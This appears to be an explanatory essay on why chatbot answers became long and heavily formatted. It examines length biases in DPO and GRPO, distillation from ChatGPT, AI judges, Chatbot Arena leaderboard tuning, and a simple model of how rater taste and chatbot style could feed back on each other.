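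Suppose training has raised the log-probability of every token by 0.02, which makes each one about 2% more likely. These increases add up to 2 for a 100-token answer and 6 for a 300-token answer. With $\beta = 0.1$, the rewards are 0.2 and 0.6. Against a rejected answer with a reward of zero, the formula gives the shorter answer a 55% chance of being chosen and the longer one 65%, although training changed every token by the same amount.

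Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* that DPO therefore learns more from pairs in which the longer answer won. DPO does give a pair less weight as the gap in reward grows, and in the example the weight falls from 0.45 to 0.35. But the longer answer has three times as many tokens to adjust, so its total influence could still be more than twice as large.

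When the longer answer loses, the same arithmetic pushes the model away from long text. If long and short answers won equally often, the two effects should roughly cancel. So the sum over tokens probably amplifies an imbalance in the data more than it creates one.

Lu and colleagues tested this with two sets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. The chosen answer was always longer in one set and always shorter in the other. They trained an earlier Tülu model, with 13 billion parameters, on each set. Its average score on five tests of knowledge, math and instruction-following rose from 49.7 to 51.0 with the longer chosen answers and fell to 40.6 with the shorter ones. When the researchers changed the formula to sample the same number of tokens from both answers, the score with the shorter chosen answers recovered to 49.7. The pairs and labels were the same, so the drop came from the formula.

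On the full dataset, ordinary DPO lengthened the model's answers from 262 tokens to 372, and the corrected formula lengthened them to 339. By that measure, the sum over tokens accounts for about 30% of the growth. Other results vary widely. With Pythia, a small open model, the correction cut dialogue answers from 250 tokens to 113 but lengthened summaries of Reddit posts from 54 to 70. Ordinary DPO barely changed the average answer length of Llama 3 8B, which Meta had already put through preference training, from 421 tokens to 422.

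*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that a different correction shortened answers by 10% to 40%. These reductions don't measure exactly how much length the algorithm added, because a formula that discounts extra tokens also discounts any preference raters had for them.

Even a small difference in length between preferred and rejected texts can lead to much longer answers. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia on Anthropic's dialogues and on Reddit summaries. Preferred texts were only 5% longer than rejected ones in the dialogues and 8% longer in the summaries, but the trained models' answers were about twice as long as those in the data. With the dialogues, most of this growth came within the first tenth of a pass through the data.

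Park and colleagues calculated the reward implied by DPO for different answers. Length had little or no connection with the reward for answers in the training data, but it explained 30% to 46% of the variation for answers the trained model wrote. As with reward models, the connection appeared in answers unlike any that raters had judged. But the data already favored longer answers, so this experiment doesn't show that DPO makes answers longer without a preference for length. Answers can also grow when DPO doesn't use the plain sum over tokens. The Tülu 3 team divided the sum by length, and Lambert's example answer from that model still came out longer.

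### Penalties that thin out over long answers

GRPO has a flaw that can affect answer length even when raters have no preference for length. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, and an answer's advantage is how far its score lies above or below the group's average. GRPO divides that advantage by the answer's length and applies the result to every token.

If two wrong answers each have an advantage of −1, each token receives −0.01 in a 100-token answer but −0.001 in a 1,000-token answer, so training discourages the longer answer's tokens only a tenth as strongly. Among correct answers, each token of a shorter one gets more of the reward. Training therefore tends to make wrong answers longer and correct ones shorter.

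In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) removed both the division by length and an adjustment for how widely the group's scores vary. They then trained a small Qwen model on math problems with the original and corrected versions, giving a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Answers grew longer under both versions as the model improved, so some of the extra length may have been useful. But under the original version, answers kept getting longer after the improvement had slowed. The correction curbed that growth and made wrong answers on test problems substantially shorter.

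Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in all five open PPO programs they checked, although the PPO formula doesn't include it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from initial training, where it is harmless because every block of text has the same length. If so, the division is a clear training artifact, since nobody chose it to make answers longer.

The effect may be small in practice. *R$^2$PO* (2026) reports that after 100 steps of GRPO, a model's wrong answers to school math problems had grown from 281 tokens to 295, while its correct answers stayed at 212. Wrong answers were already longer before training, perhaps because harder problems take more work. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) also found that a model trained with GRPO wrote longer wrong answers than right ones, but that gap may not be due to GRPO. *RL in Name Only?*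 (2025) offers a more direct comparison. With a simpler training method that has the same bias, training on both right and wrong answers produced longer outputs than training on right answers alone.

Dividing by length doesn't always make responses longer. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the resulting bias has little effect in GRPO because the influences of right and wrong answers usually balance. In GSPO, a related algorithm, right answers dominate, and the same bias makes responses shorter.

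This mainly concerns reasoning. In math training, nearly all the text is reasoning that leads to a short final answer, and many chatbots now keep that reasoning separate from the reply. GRPO can also affect ordinary replies if a developer uses it with a reward model. In *BiasReducer*'s experiment, however, answers grew by only 11 words when the reward model was less biased. Dividing by length also doesn't specifically encourage headers or bold text.

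### Example answers and web text

A model can also pick up a style by copying example answers, with no comparison between better and worse ones. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* by training a classifier, a program that recognizes which model wrote a text. They took versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Google's Gemma 2 that had gone through only initial training, and trained both on the same dialogues written by ChatGPT. The classifier's accuracy in telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing would give 50%.

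The researchers also trained two copies of a Qwen model, one on the finished Llama assistant's answers and the other on the finished Gemma assistant's. The classifier told the copies apart 98.9% of the time. This is strong evidence that example answers can set a model's style, although the classifier used the whole text, not only its layout. Raters may still have influenced the results indirectly, because ChatGPT and the two assistants had already gone through post-training.

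If the people who write training examples follow a formatting guideline, the model can learn it regardless of anyone's taste. OpenAI's first Model Spec, written partly for data labelers, comes close to such a guideline. It made markdown and "a chatty style with clarifying questions" the default in interactive chat. Another default, listed in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, was "Be thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits". A labeler who followed these defaults would write in markdown even if they preferred plain paragraphs.

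But OpenAI published the document before using it in that form. InstructGPT's demonstrations were short. When Lambert prompted the Tülu 3 model that had been trained only on examples, it answered in plain paragraphs. So although examples can clearly teach a layout, it is much less clear that written guidelines gave the leading chatbots theirs.

Markdown may also come from the text used in initial training, since programmers use it widely in documentation and on forums. But familiarity with markdown doesn't make a model use it by default. Sun and colleagues reduced texts to their markdown and used the classifier to identify which of four models had written each one. It was right 77.7% of the time for finished assistants and 38.5% for the same models before post-training, where guessing would give 25%. The researchers think the models mostly wrote plain text before post-training. Some of the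 difference may come from the prompts, because the assistants were answering questions while the models without post-training were continuing passages from the web.

Initial training and post-training are also becoming harder to tell apart. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 models answered every math question in a test before any post-training, without the special markers that usually indicate a chat. They suspect that the developer had included questions paired with answers in the initial training text. If chatbots wrote those answers, the models could have learned conventions of length and formatting from them. Liu and colleagues didn't examine layout, so this is speculation.

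### Developers' rules on layout and length

Developers can also set a chatbot's layout directly. In an updated Model Spec, OpenAI gives default guidance on formatting and delivery in a section called "Use appropriate style". The stated goal is clarity and usability, and the examples of good style include "neat bullet points". In the February version, OpenAI (2025) says it prefers to write defaults as guidelines that context can override. For instance, a request to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI also tells models in that version to avoid errors of formatting, fact and reasoning.

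Anthropic gives its chatbot rules through a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives at the start of each conversation. Willison (2026) notes that the company publishes current and past system prompts for its consumer apps, so readers can follow changes in the rules.

Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026), the prompt for a model released in July, allows lists when a user asks for them or when the content is complex enough for them to help. It instructs the model to keep answers brief and focused, with short caveats, and to explain things with a high-level summary unless the user requests more depth.

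Anthropic was stricter with another model, Claude Fable 5. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, compares its rules with those for its successor:

| Situation | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports and explanations | Prose without bullets or numbered lists, unless the user asks for a list or ranking | Lists when the user asks or when they help with complex content |
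| Personal or emotional chats | Prose in typical conversation, unless the user asks for lists | No formatting, because it can make the tone too formal |
| Refusals | No bullet points | No bullet points |

Breunig thinks the near-ban on bullets partly explains why Fable 5 and Opus 5 wrote badly. In his view, they packed curt points into dense paragraphs, as if writing a list without the bullets. The near-ban could help explain Fable 5's writing, but Anthropic's published prompt for Opus 5 doesn't contain one. The habit may therefore come from training, and the rule may change only how it looks on the page.

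In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, Willison (2025) suggests that a system prompt is often a list of things the model did before its developer told it not to. If so, Anthropic's limits on bullets and length suggest that training had made Claude's answers too long and too heavily bulleted. These rules can explain why a chatbot uses less formatting than it otherwise would, but not where the formatting came from.

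Other instructions can lengthen answers whether or not raters like the added text. Anthropic tells Opus 5 to point out that it isn't a lawyer or financial advisor when it answers legal or financial questions. If a user asks for the case for one side of a dispute, Claude should end its answer with opposing views or factual disputes, even if it agrees with that side.

Rules in a system prompt take effect without retraining the model, which makes them the most direct of the possible causes. Sun and colleagues found that models wrote in plain text, or in a single short paragraph, when prompted to. But neither Anthropic nor Breunig has published counts of lists before and after a rule changed, so the size of the effect in ordinary use is unknown. Developers may also write rules in response to complaints, in which case the rules reflect users' tastes even though no rater compared two answers.

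### Recognizing a chatbot by its markdown

If all chatbots had learned exactly the same preference, their layouts should be hard to tell apart. Sun and colleagues collected answers to the same prompts from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Their classifier correctly identified the chatbot from the full text 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

They then replaced the words with "xxx" and kept only the formatting: bold and italic marks, headers, numbered lists, bullet points and code blocks. The classifier was still right 73.1% of the time. Claude wrote many answers with no bold text or headers. ChatGPT often put a header above the answer and bolded the main point of each numbered item, where Claude used a plain list.

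Small differences can be enough to tell chatbots apart with high accuracy. Two chatbots could use lists equally often and still be easy to distinguish if only one put bold labels in front of the items. The result is compatible with raters everywhere liking structure, but that preference doesn't determine which kind of structure a chatbot uses. Claude's sparing use of markdown also fits the Arena's results, where Claude models rose once the ranking corrected for style.

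### Long answers to short questions

Length varies even more. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) introduced YapBench, 304 prompts for which a very short answer is enough. Some are unclear or empty messages, such as a row of dots, for which a good reply is a brief request for clarification. The others ask for a single fact or one line of code.

For each prompt, the researchers wrote the shortest answer they considered correct, clear and sufficient, and counted how many more characters a model used. They left out markdown symbols and any separately reported reasoning. A model's overall score is the average of its median excess in the three categories. They gave the models no system prompt, so the results reflect habits from training more than the rules in a consumer app. The following are some of the 76 entries:

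| Model | Overall | Unclear messages | Facts | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22.7 | 18 | 36 | 14 |
| GLM-4.7 | 66.3 | 138.5 | 58.5 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 |
| GPT-5 | 100.7 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 167.2 | 57.5 | 48.5 | 395.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 333.2 | 231 | 125 | 643.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 539.8 | 391 | 195.5 | 1,033 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,427 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 |

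When asked to name the largest planet in the solar system, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered with one word, "Jupiter". DeepSeek-V3.2 unnecessarily added bullet points on the planet's size, mass, composition and Great Red Spot, and a closing summary that called Jupiter "the undisputed king of the planets".

A shared preference for longer answers could explain why every model in the test exceeded the minimum. Training might have rewarded detail on open questions, and the habit might then have spread to questions that don't need it. But the researchers chose the minimal answers themselves and didn't ask raters to compare them with longer ones. Some people may prefer a full sentence or an extra fact about Jupiter to the minimal answer.

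A shared preference explains the differences between models much less well. GLM-4.5 produced more than 20 times as much extra text as GLM-4.7, a later model from the same developer. Raters' tastes are unlikely to have changed that much between two versions. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced over three times as much extra text as Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model from the same generation.

One possible reason is that a small model's reward score is easier to raise by adding words than by improving the content. But model size doesn't consistently explain the pattern, since GPT-4.1 mini's excess (75.7) was less than half that of the full GPT-4.1 (168).

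The differences don't rule out that raters influence length and formatting. Developers hire different raters, give them different instructions, and vary in how hard they train toward a reward score and how strongly they correct for length. The same rater preference could therefore lead to a long-winded model at one company and a concise one at another. The results do show that developers' choices matter a great deal, regardless of what raters prefer.

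Extra text also doesn't grow steadily with each generation. Across the 57 models with known release dates, newer ones tended to write slightly more, but the correlation was only 0.21, so release date accounts for about 4% of the variation. Among OpenAI's models, the extra text rose from 23 characters for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 253 for GPT-4 Turbo, then fell to 101 for GPT-5 and 87 for GPT-5.2.

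## How did the conventions spread from one assistant to another?

Copying is the best-documented route. A model trained on another chatbot's answers quickly picks up their lists, length and closing summaries, even if it learns few new facts. AI judges and leaderboards spread a preference for certain kinds of answers rather than the answers themselves, and their effect depends on which judge or ranking a developer uses. Labelers who have a chatbot do their work could bring its standards into data labeled as human, but the evidence for that is mostly indirect.

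### Training on ChatGPT's answers

Soon after ChatGPT's launch, developers began to improve open models cheaply by training them on answers from OpenAI's models. Training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher) is called distillation. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested what the student learns. They collected about 50,000 dialogues that ChatGPT users had posted online, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on Discord. They trained GPT-2 and Meta's LLaMA to imitate this material.

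The researchers measured style by comparing LLaMA's answers with ChatGPT's answers to the same prompts. They also had ChatGPT answer each prompt a second time to estimate how closely a perfect copy would match it.

| Measure | LLaMA before | After 20 million tokens | After 150 million tokens | ChatGPT's second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
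| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Has an authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

By the end of its training, the LLaMA model taught to imitate ChatGPT used lists in nearly the same places as ChatGPT. The first 20 million tokens of training closed 72% of the gap between LLaMA and ChatGPT in the use of summary paragraphs. Nobody compared answers with and without a summary during this training, so the model picked up the habit from the examples without a rater rewarding it.

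In one example, ChatGPT and the copy explain how one family of learning algorithms improves on another. Both answers begin with an overview, continue with a list and end with a paragraph that starts with "Overall", but ChatGPT's is mostly correct and the copy's is entirely wrong.

Crowd workers often missed such errors. About 70 of them made blind comparisons on 255 prompts and rated roughly 70% of the best copy's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on a test of factual questions, the larger LLaMA model's score fell from 20 to 15 after training on the ChatGPT dialogues, while ChatGPT scored 31. Distillation can still pass on knowledge if the examples cover it. When the researchers trained the same model on ChatGPT-written questions and answers that resembled the test, it scored 27.

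Untrained LLaMA often failed to follow instructions at all, while the copies stayed on topic, so the ratings don't show that workers were rewarding lists or summaries in particular. Still, a developer who relied on crowd workers would have concluded that the copies were nearly as good as the original, and would have had no reason to change their style.

Gudibande and colleagues collected these dialogues from the public web without querying ChatGPT. A later developer could therefore pick up similar text in a general collection of web pages without meaning to copy anyone.

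### Does a copied style last?

Developers usually keep training a model after distillation, which could erase what it copied from its teacher. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) looked for traces of the teacher in models that other groups had trained further. It covered 12 public models and the two small Qwen math models they were built from, which had learned from answers by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model.

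One method for identifying a student model's teacher replaces each word with its part of speech and counts sequences of three to five parts of speech. It averages the counts for each possible teacher and removes the patterns that all of them use at similar rates. It then checks whether the student is closer to one teacher than the possible teachers usually are to each other.

The method correctly traced all 12 models to DeepSeek-R1 on each of four sets of prompts, two about math and two conversational. It did not attribute the original Qwen models, which had not been trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, to that teacher. It was less accurate on single answers, picking DeepSeek-R1 in 71% to 85% of cases when the researchers compared the possible teachers one prompt at a time.

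Ten of the 12 models had gone through reinforcement learning or similar training that used no more of DeepSeek-R1's answers, so the sentence patterns had persisted through it. Headers and bullet points may not persist in the same way, because a reward model that favors or penalizes markdown could change a student model's layout while leaving its grammar much the same.

Whether a style passes to the student also depends on how the developer measures the difference between the two models. Let $T(v)$ be the probability that the teacher writes token $v$ next, and $S(v)$ the probability that the student does. Two common measures are

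$$\text{forward KL} = \sum_v T(v)\log\frac{T(v)}{S(v)}, \qquad \text{reverse KL} = \sum_v S(v)\log\frac{S(v)}{T(v)}$$

Ordinary training on a teacher's answers amounts to minimizing forward KL, which keeps growing as the student becomes less likely to produce something the teacher often produces. Reverse KL mainly penalizes the student for writing things the teacher is unlikely to write. Suppose the teacher opens half its answers with a header and the student opens 1% that way. If the only choice is between a header and a plain opening, forward KL is 1.61 and reverse KL is 0.64. If the student's rate were 0.01%, forward KL would rise to 3.91 but reverse KL only to 0.69, because the teacher often writes a plain opening too.

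*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning* (2026) tested whether student models pick up a teacher's habit of writing in Spanish, which is more conspicuous than formatting. The students picked it up in most setups, including when they trained with reverse KL on the teacher's text. The exception was a student that trained with reverse KL on its own text. Lists and headers may behave the same way, but the experiment did not include them.

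Copying has not made the leading assistants identical. The classifier that Sun and colleagues trained could nearly always tell them apart. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) compared successive Claude, GPT and Gemini models on 500 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Over about a year, the three families became more alike in how much they complimented the user, but their use of bold and italics still differed notably, both between companies and between models from the same company. If copying helped spread the conventions among these companies, it spread the general form more than any one layout.

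The public does not know how much the leading companies have copied each other. Some developers of open models disclose which other models' answers they used for training. OLMo 2, for example, was trained partly on answers from GPT-4o. Providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic now prohibit customers from using their models' outputs to train competing models, and both have reported attempts to collect outputs for that purpose.

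### AI judges in benchmarks and training data

An AI judge can spread a style without supplying any of the text. In AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 prompts, GPT-4 decides whether a model's answer is better than a reference answer that GPT-4 also wrote. Developers who wanted a high score had a reason to match GPT-4's preferences, at least until a later version corrected for length. In UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 64,000 prompts, GPT-4 rated four models' answers to each prompt, so a model trained on the ratings learns those preferences directly.

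Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo the same kind of test as their reward models, using pairs of answers that differed in only one feature. With ties counted as half a win, it chose the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, the version with links 87.25%, the version with emojis 86.75% and the version with lists 75.75%.

Because the wording was otherwise the same, better content can't explain these preferences. But people didn't judge the same pairs, so the test doesn't show how much of the preference was specific to GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers compared GPT-4 with people using existing preference data, and concluded that GPT-4 favored emojis and links while human voters did not. The difference for links is small. In UltraFeedback, links appeared in 3.2% of the answers GPT-4 preferred and 2.3% of those it rejected. In a set of Arena votes, they appeared in 1.2% of the answers people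 preferred and 1.1% of those they rejected.

The instructions a judge receives may also affect its biases. Preferred answers were 36% longer than rejected ones in AlpacaEval but only 13% longer in UltraFeedback, although GPT-4 judged both. Zhang and colleagues suggest that UltraFeedback shows weaker biases because its judge rates qualities such as truthfulness separately instead of making one overall choice. The two collections also contain different answers, which could explain some of the gap.

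#### People and GPT-4 Turbo on the same answers

The MultiPref dataset allows a fairer comparison because two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo all judged the same 10,000 pairs of answers. Findeis and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash decide which answer in each pair was wordier, more structured and so on. For each feature, the table shows the percentage of pairs in which the answer with more of it won, minus the percentage in which that answer lost. Pairs with no clear difference in the feature count as neither a win nor a loss.

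| Feature | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 30–32 | 37 | 38 |
| More structured formatting | 22–23 | 25–26 | 29 |
| More bold and italic text | 15–16 | 16–17 | 21 |

GPT-4 Turbo favored wordier answers only slightly more than non-experts did, and the gap between non-experts and experts was larger. Its preference for formatting was a few points stronger than that of either group. A developer who replaced non-expert labelers with GPT-4 Turbo would therefore have barely changed the preference for length and somewhat strengthened the preference for formatting. These figures are all correlations, and the wordier or more structured answers may also have been better.

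#### Newer judges

Later models' judgments vary more on length than on markdown. *Judging the Judges*, published in April 2026, tested five models from 2024 and 2025 as judges. Some pairs presented the same content in markdown and in plain prose. In 50 other pairs, one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. Each score below is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the markdown or padded version, minus the share in which it chose the other.

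| Judge | Markdown over prose | Padded over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Claude Sonnet 4 slightly disfavored padding, although the test was small and its score comes from a difference of only six pairs. It did not simply prefer short answers, since all five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time when the other had been cut off.

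The habits a model learns from a judge therefore depend on which judge the developer picks. Training on Claude Sonnet 4's choices would probably encourage markdown but not padding, while training on Llama 3.3's would encourage both. Training on GPT-4o's would do little to encourage either, whereas Zhang and colleagues found a strong preference for formatting in GPT-4 Turbo.

### Tuning a model for the leaderboard

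A public ranking can spread the conventions if developers build models to please its voters. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and promoted its high rank in Chatbot Arena. But the ranked model was an "experimental chat version", not the one Meta had released. The Decoder reported that the experimental version dropped from second place to fifth with style control, which adjusts the ranking for length and formatting.

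In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They released more than 2,000 of its matches, said they were updating their policies and added the public version to the ranking. That version ranked 32nd, according to a social media post in TechEdt's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

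Findeis and colleagues used the released matches to compare the two versions. They gave the public model the same prompts and had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge each pair of answers. The experimental version was wordier in at least 97% of the pairs and used more bold and italic text in at least 96%. It was also much more enthusiastic, less formal and somewhat less strict about following the format a user requested.

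Length and markdown probably don't explain all of the experimental version's success. It fell three places when LMArena corrected for them, while the public version ranked about 30 places lower. It fell further when LMArena also adjusted for tone and emojis, so voters may have liked its tone. Its answers may also have been better in other ways. The comparison is rough because the ranks may come from different views of the leaderboard.

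The episode is good evidence that leaderboards put pressure on developers, but weaker evidence that the resulting style spread, because people who downloaded Maverick got the plainer version.

#### Choosing among private versions

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes a less visible way to tune for votes. Developers could test several unreleased versions of a model in the Arena and publish only the best. The researchers counted 27 such versions from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. Several of them worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

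Picking the highest score rewards luck as well as quality. When Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, one scored 1,069 and the other 1,052. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059. Arena replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped. It estimated that luck adds about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and that this gain disappears as new votes come in. It also said any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for.

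Arena promised to mark a model's score as provisional if its developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, and to keep the mark until the released model had received 2,000 new votes. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison wrote that he was disappointed with Arena's earliest responses because they did not address the incentive to submit dozens of models and keep the one with the highest score.

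Lasting differences between versions matter more than luck in spreading the conventions, because new votes erase a lucky score but not the advantage voters keep giving to longer answers. Suppose a developer tests 27 versions that are equally good but differ in typical length, with a standard deviation of a quarter of a unit on the length scale used in the Arena's 2024 regression. Each quarter unit is worth about 11 rating points. The highest of 27 random draws from a bell curve is on average about two standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's answers would be about half a unit longer than average, adding about 22 points to its rating.

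The example works even if nobody wants longer answers. Arena argues that any substantial gain from testing must come from real improvements to a model, but extra length can look like an improvement in a ranking without style control. Style control would remove most of that advantage.

#### Training on Arena data

Developers can also train on the data they collect in the Arena. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%. To see how useful such data are, they trained three copies of a Cohere model on mixtures in which 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples came from Arena matches. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, the copies beat a small Llama 3.1 model 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time, respectively. Their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

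Arena objected that ArenaHard uses an AI judge, in this case GPT-4o, and no human votes, so the result is weak evidence about Arena's own ranking. The experiment also doesn't show whether the model had learned a style that the judge liked or had become better at the kinds of questions Arena users ask. Singh and colleagues did not report how the length or layout of the answers changed. They did find that questions repeat, with 7.3% of the prompts they collected in December 2024 appearing again word for word in January 2025.

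Training on Arena matches can also be a form of copying, because a developer who trains on the winning answers imitates the chatbots that wrote them.

### Which routes reach data labeled as human?

AI-made standards enter data labeled as human most directly when labelers use chatbots. Distillation and AI judging can use AI output openly, as UltraFeedback does with GPT-4's ratings. The source becomes harder to see when developers pool several collections. Zhang and colleagues describe one set of 700,000 pairs that combines Anthropic's human choices with UltraFeedback and other collections. A reward model trained on that set preferred bold text 95.5% of the time, but the rate alone is not enough to tell how much of that preference came from people.

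John Schulman suspected that some hired workers paste their tasks into a chatbot. Gudibande and colleagues observed in 2023 that using language models to help crowd workers had become common. Neither gave a figure for how many workers do this, and the effect would depend on that number and on what the workers were hired to do.

If someone asked to write an example answer pastes in a chatbot's instead, the chatbot's layout enters the training data directly, as it did when LLaMA was trained on ChatGPT's dialogues. In those dialogues, however, all the answers came from ChatGPT. A few pasted answers among many written by people would have a weaker effect, unless later preference training amplified it.

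When a labeler pastes a comparison between two answers into a chatbot, the AI's choice can be recorded as the labeler's own. In the small human test from *Judging the Judges*, people chose markdown 57% of the time, while four AI judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. If one in five labelers secretly submitted the choice of such a judge, the recorded human preference for markdown would rise from 57% to between 60% and 65%. That change is modest, but in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, deliberately biased pairs shifted a reward model even when they made up less than 1% of the data.

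Ordinary quality checks might not reveal the problem. Developers often measure how much labelers agree, and labelers who consult the same chatbot will tend to agree more, so their work could look more reliable than that of labelers who read the answers themselves.

Arena votes are less exposed to this because unpaid volunteers have little reason to ask another chatbot which reply is better. But the volunteers choose only between chatbots' answers. If both replies come with headers, a long list and a summary, a voter who wanted two plain sentences has to pick one, declare a tie or mark both as bad, and none of those votes records what was missing.

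## Have raters come to expect answers in this form?

There is no direct evidence yet that using chatbots makes people value length or formatting more. Even before ChatGPT, people tended to choose longer answers and found lists easier to use than paragraphs. Later studies show that people's preferences about AI can change with use, but none has tracked how the same people's responses to length or layout change as they gain experience.

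### What a loop requires

Headers and bullets can spread to every assistant through copying between models, even if nobody's idea of a good answer changes. For a feedback loop to exist, seeing such answers must change what people count as good, and their new preferences must then reach the training data.

Answers can also become longer and more heavily formatted from one generation of models to the next while raters' tastes stay the same, so such a trend wouldn't prove that tastes have changed. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a cycle in which preference data record what people approve of, training amplifies it, and whatever it crowds out becomes rarer in later data. They were describing flattery and friendliness, but long, formatted answers could crowd out plain paragraphs in the same way.

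People can also expect a form of answer without liking it. A regular chatbot user may be surprised by an answer in two plain sentences and still be glad to get it. A change in expectations would affect preference training only if it changed which answers people choose.

### A simple model of the loop

The following model is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let $w_0$ be how strongly people favored the conventions before they used chatbots, $w$ how strongly they favor them now, and $s$ how strong the conventions are in the answers they see. Exposure moves taste a fraction $a$ of the way from its starting point toward that style:

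$$w = (1-a)\,w_0 + a\,s$$

Training then turns taste into style. If $s = k\,w$, a value of $k$ above 1 means that training exaggerates what raters like. Substituting $kw$ for $s$ and solving for $w$ gives the level at which taste settles:

$$w = \frac{(1-a)\,w_0}{1-ak}, \qquad ak < 1$$

With $k = 1.5$ and the original taste set to 1, the results are:

| Influence of exposure ($a$) | Taste settles at | Style settles at |
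|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 0.2 | 1.14 | 1.71 |
| 0.6 | 4.00 | 6.00 |

Tripling $a$ from 0.2 to 0.6 raises the growth in taste from 14% to 300%. When $a$ is 0.6, each extra unit of taste produces 1.5 units of style, which add 0.9 units to taste in the next round. When $a$ is 0.2, they add only 0.3, so the effect soon dies out. If $ak$ reached 1, taste in the model would grow forever, although real readers would presumably tire of the style.

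In this model, exposure changes taste only if training exaggerates or weakens what people like. When training does neither ($k = 1$), taste settles at $w_0$ for any $a$ below 1, because people see only as much of the form as they already wanted.

The loop also takes longer to settle when $a$ is larger. With $a = 0.2$, taste reaches 1.10 after one round of training and exposure and 1.13 after two, which is close to its final level. With $a = 0.6$, it reaches 1.30 after one round and 2.95 after ten, and is still rising.

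A single survey can't reveal $a$. Suppose researchers find that taste is now 1.6 and style is 2.4, so that $k$ is 1.5. Each of these histories would lead to exactly those measurements:

| Influence of exposure ($a$) | Original taste ($w_0$) | Taste now | Style now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2.4 |

In the top row, people have always liked this form as much as they do now, while in the bottom row, three quarters of their liking for it comes from exposure to chatbots. A larger survey would measure how much people like the form now more precisely, but it wouldn't help show which row is correct.

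Researchers need either a measurement from before people used chatbots or two groups who have seen different styles. If the groups began with the same taste, $w_0$ cancels out:

$$a = \frac{w_1 - w_2}{s_1 - s_2}$$

For example, researchers could randomly assign people to a heavily formatted assistant or a plain one for a few months, then ask everyone to choose between the same pairs of answers. If the assistants' styles were 2.4 and 0.8 and the groups' tastes ended up at 1.6 and 1.28, the tastes would differ by 0.32 and the styles by 1.6, so $a$ would be 0.32 divided by 1.6, or 0.2.

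### What people chose before ChatGPT

Research from before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 gives some idea of what people preferred before they had used it. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) had people compare short summaries of Reddit posts and trained models on their choices, much as OpenAI later did for InstructGPT. The trained models wrote longer summaries than the Reddit users had. Correcting for length lowered people's preference for the models' summaries by about five percentage points, but they still preferred the larger model's summaries to the Reddit users' about 65% of the time. The models' biggest advantage was that they covered more of the post's important information, so people may have liked the longer summaries largely for their content.

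The same researchers also had people improve summaries with small edits and asked others to choose between the original and edited versions. The table shows how often people chose the improved version and how often the larger model's reward model scored it higher.

| | All edits | Edits that shortened the summary |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84.1% | 76.4% |
| Reward model | 82.8% | 62.6% |

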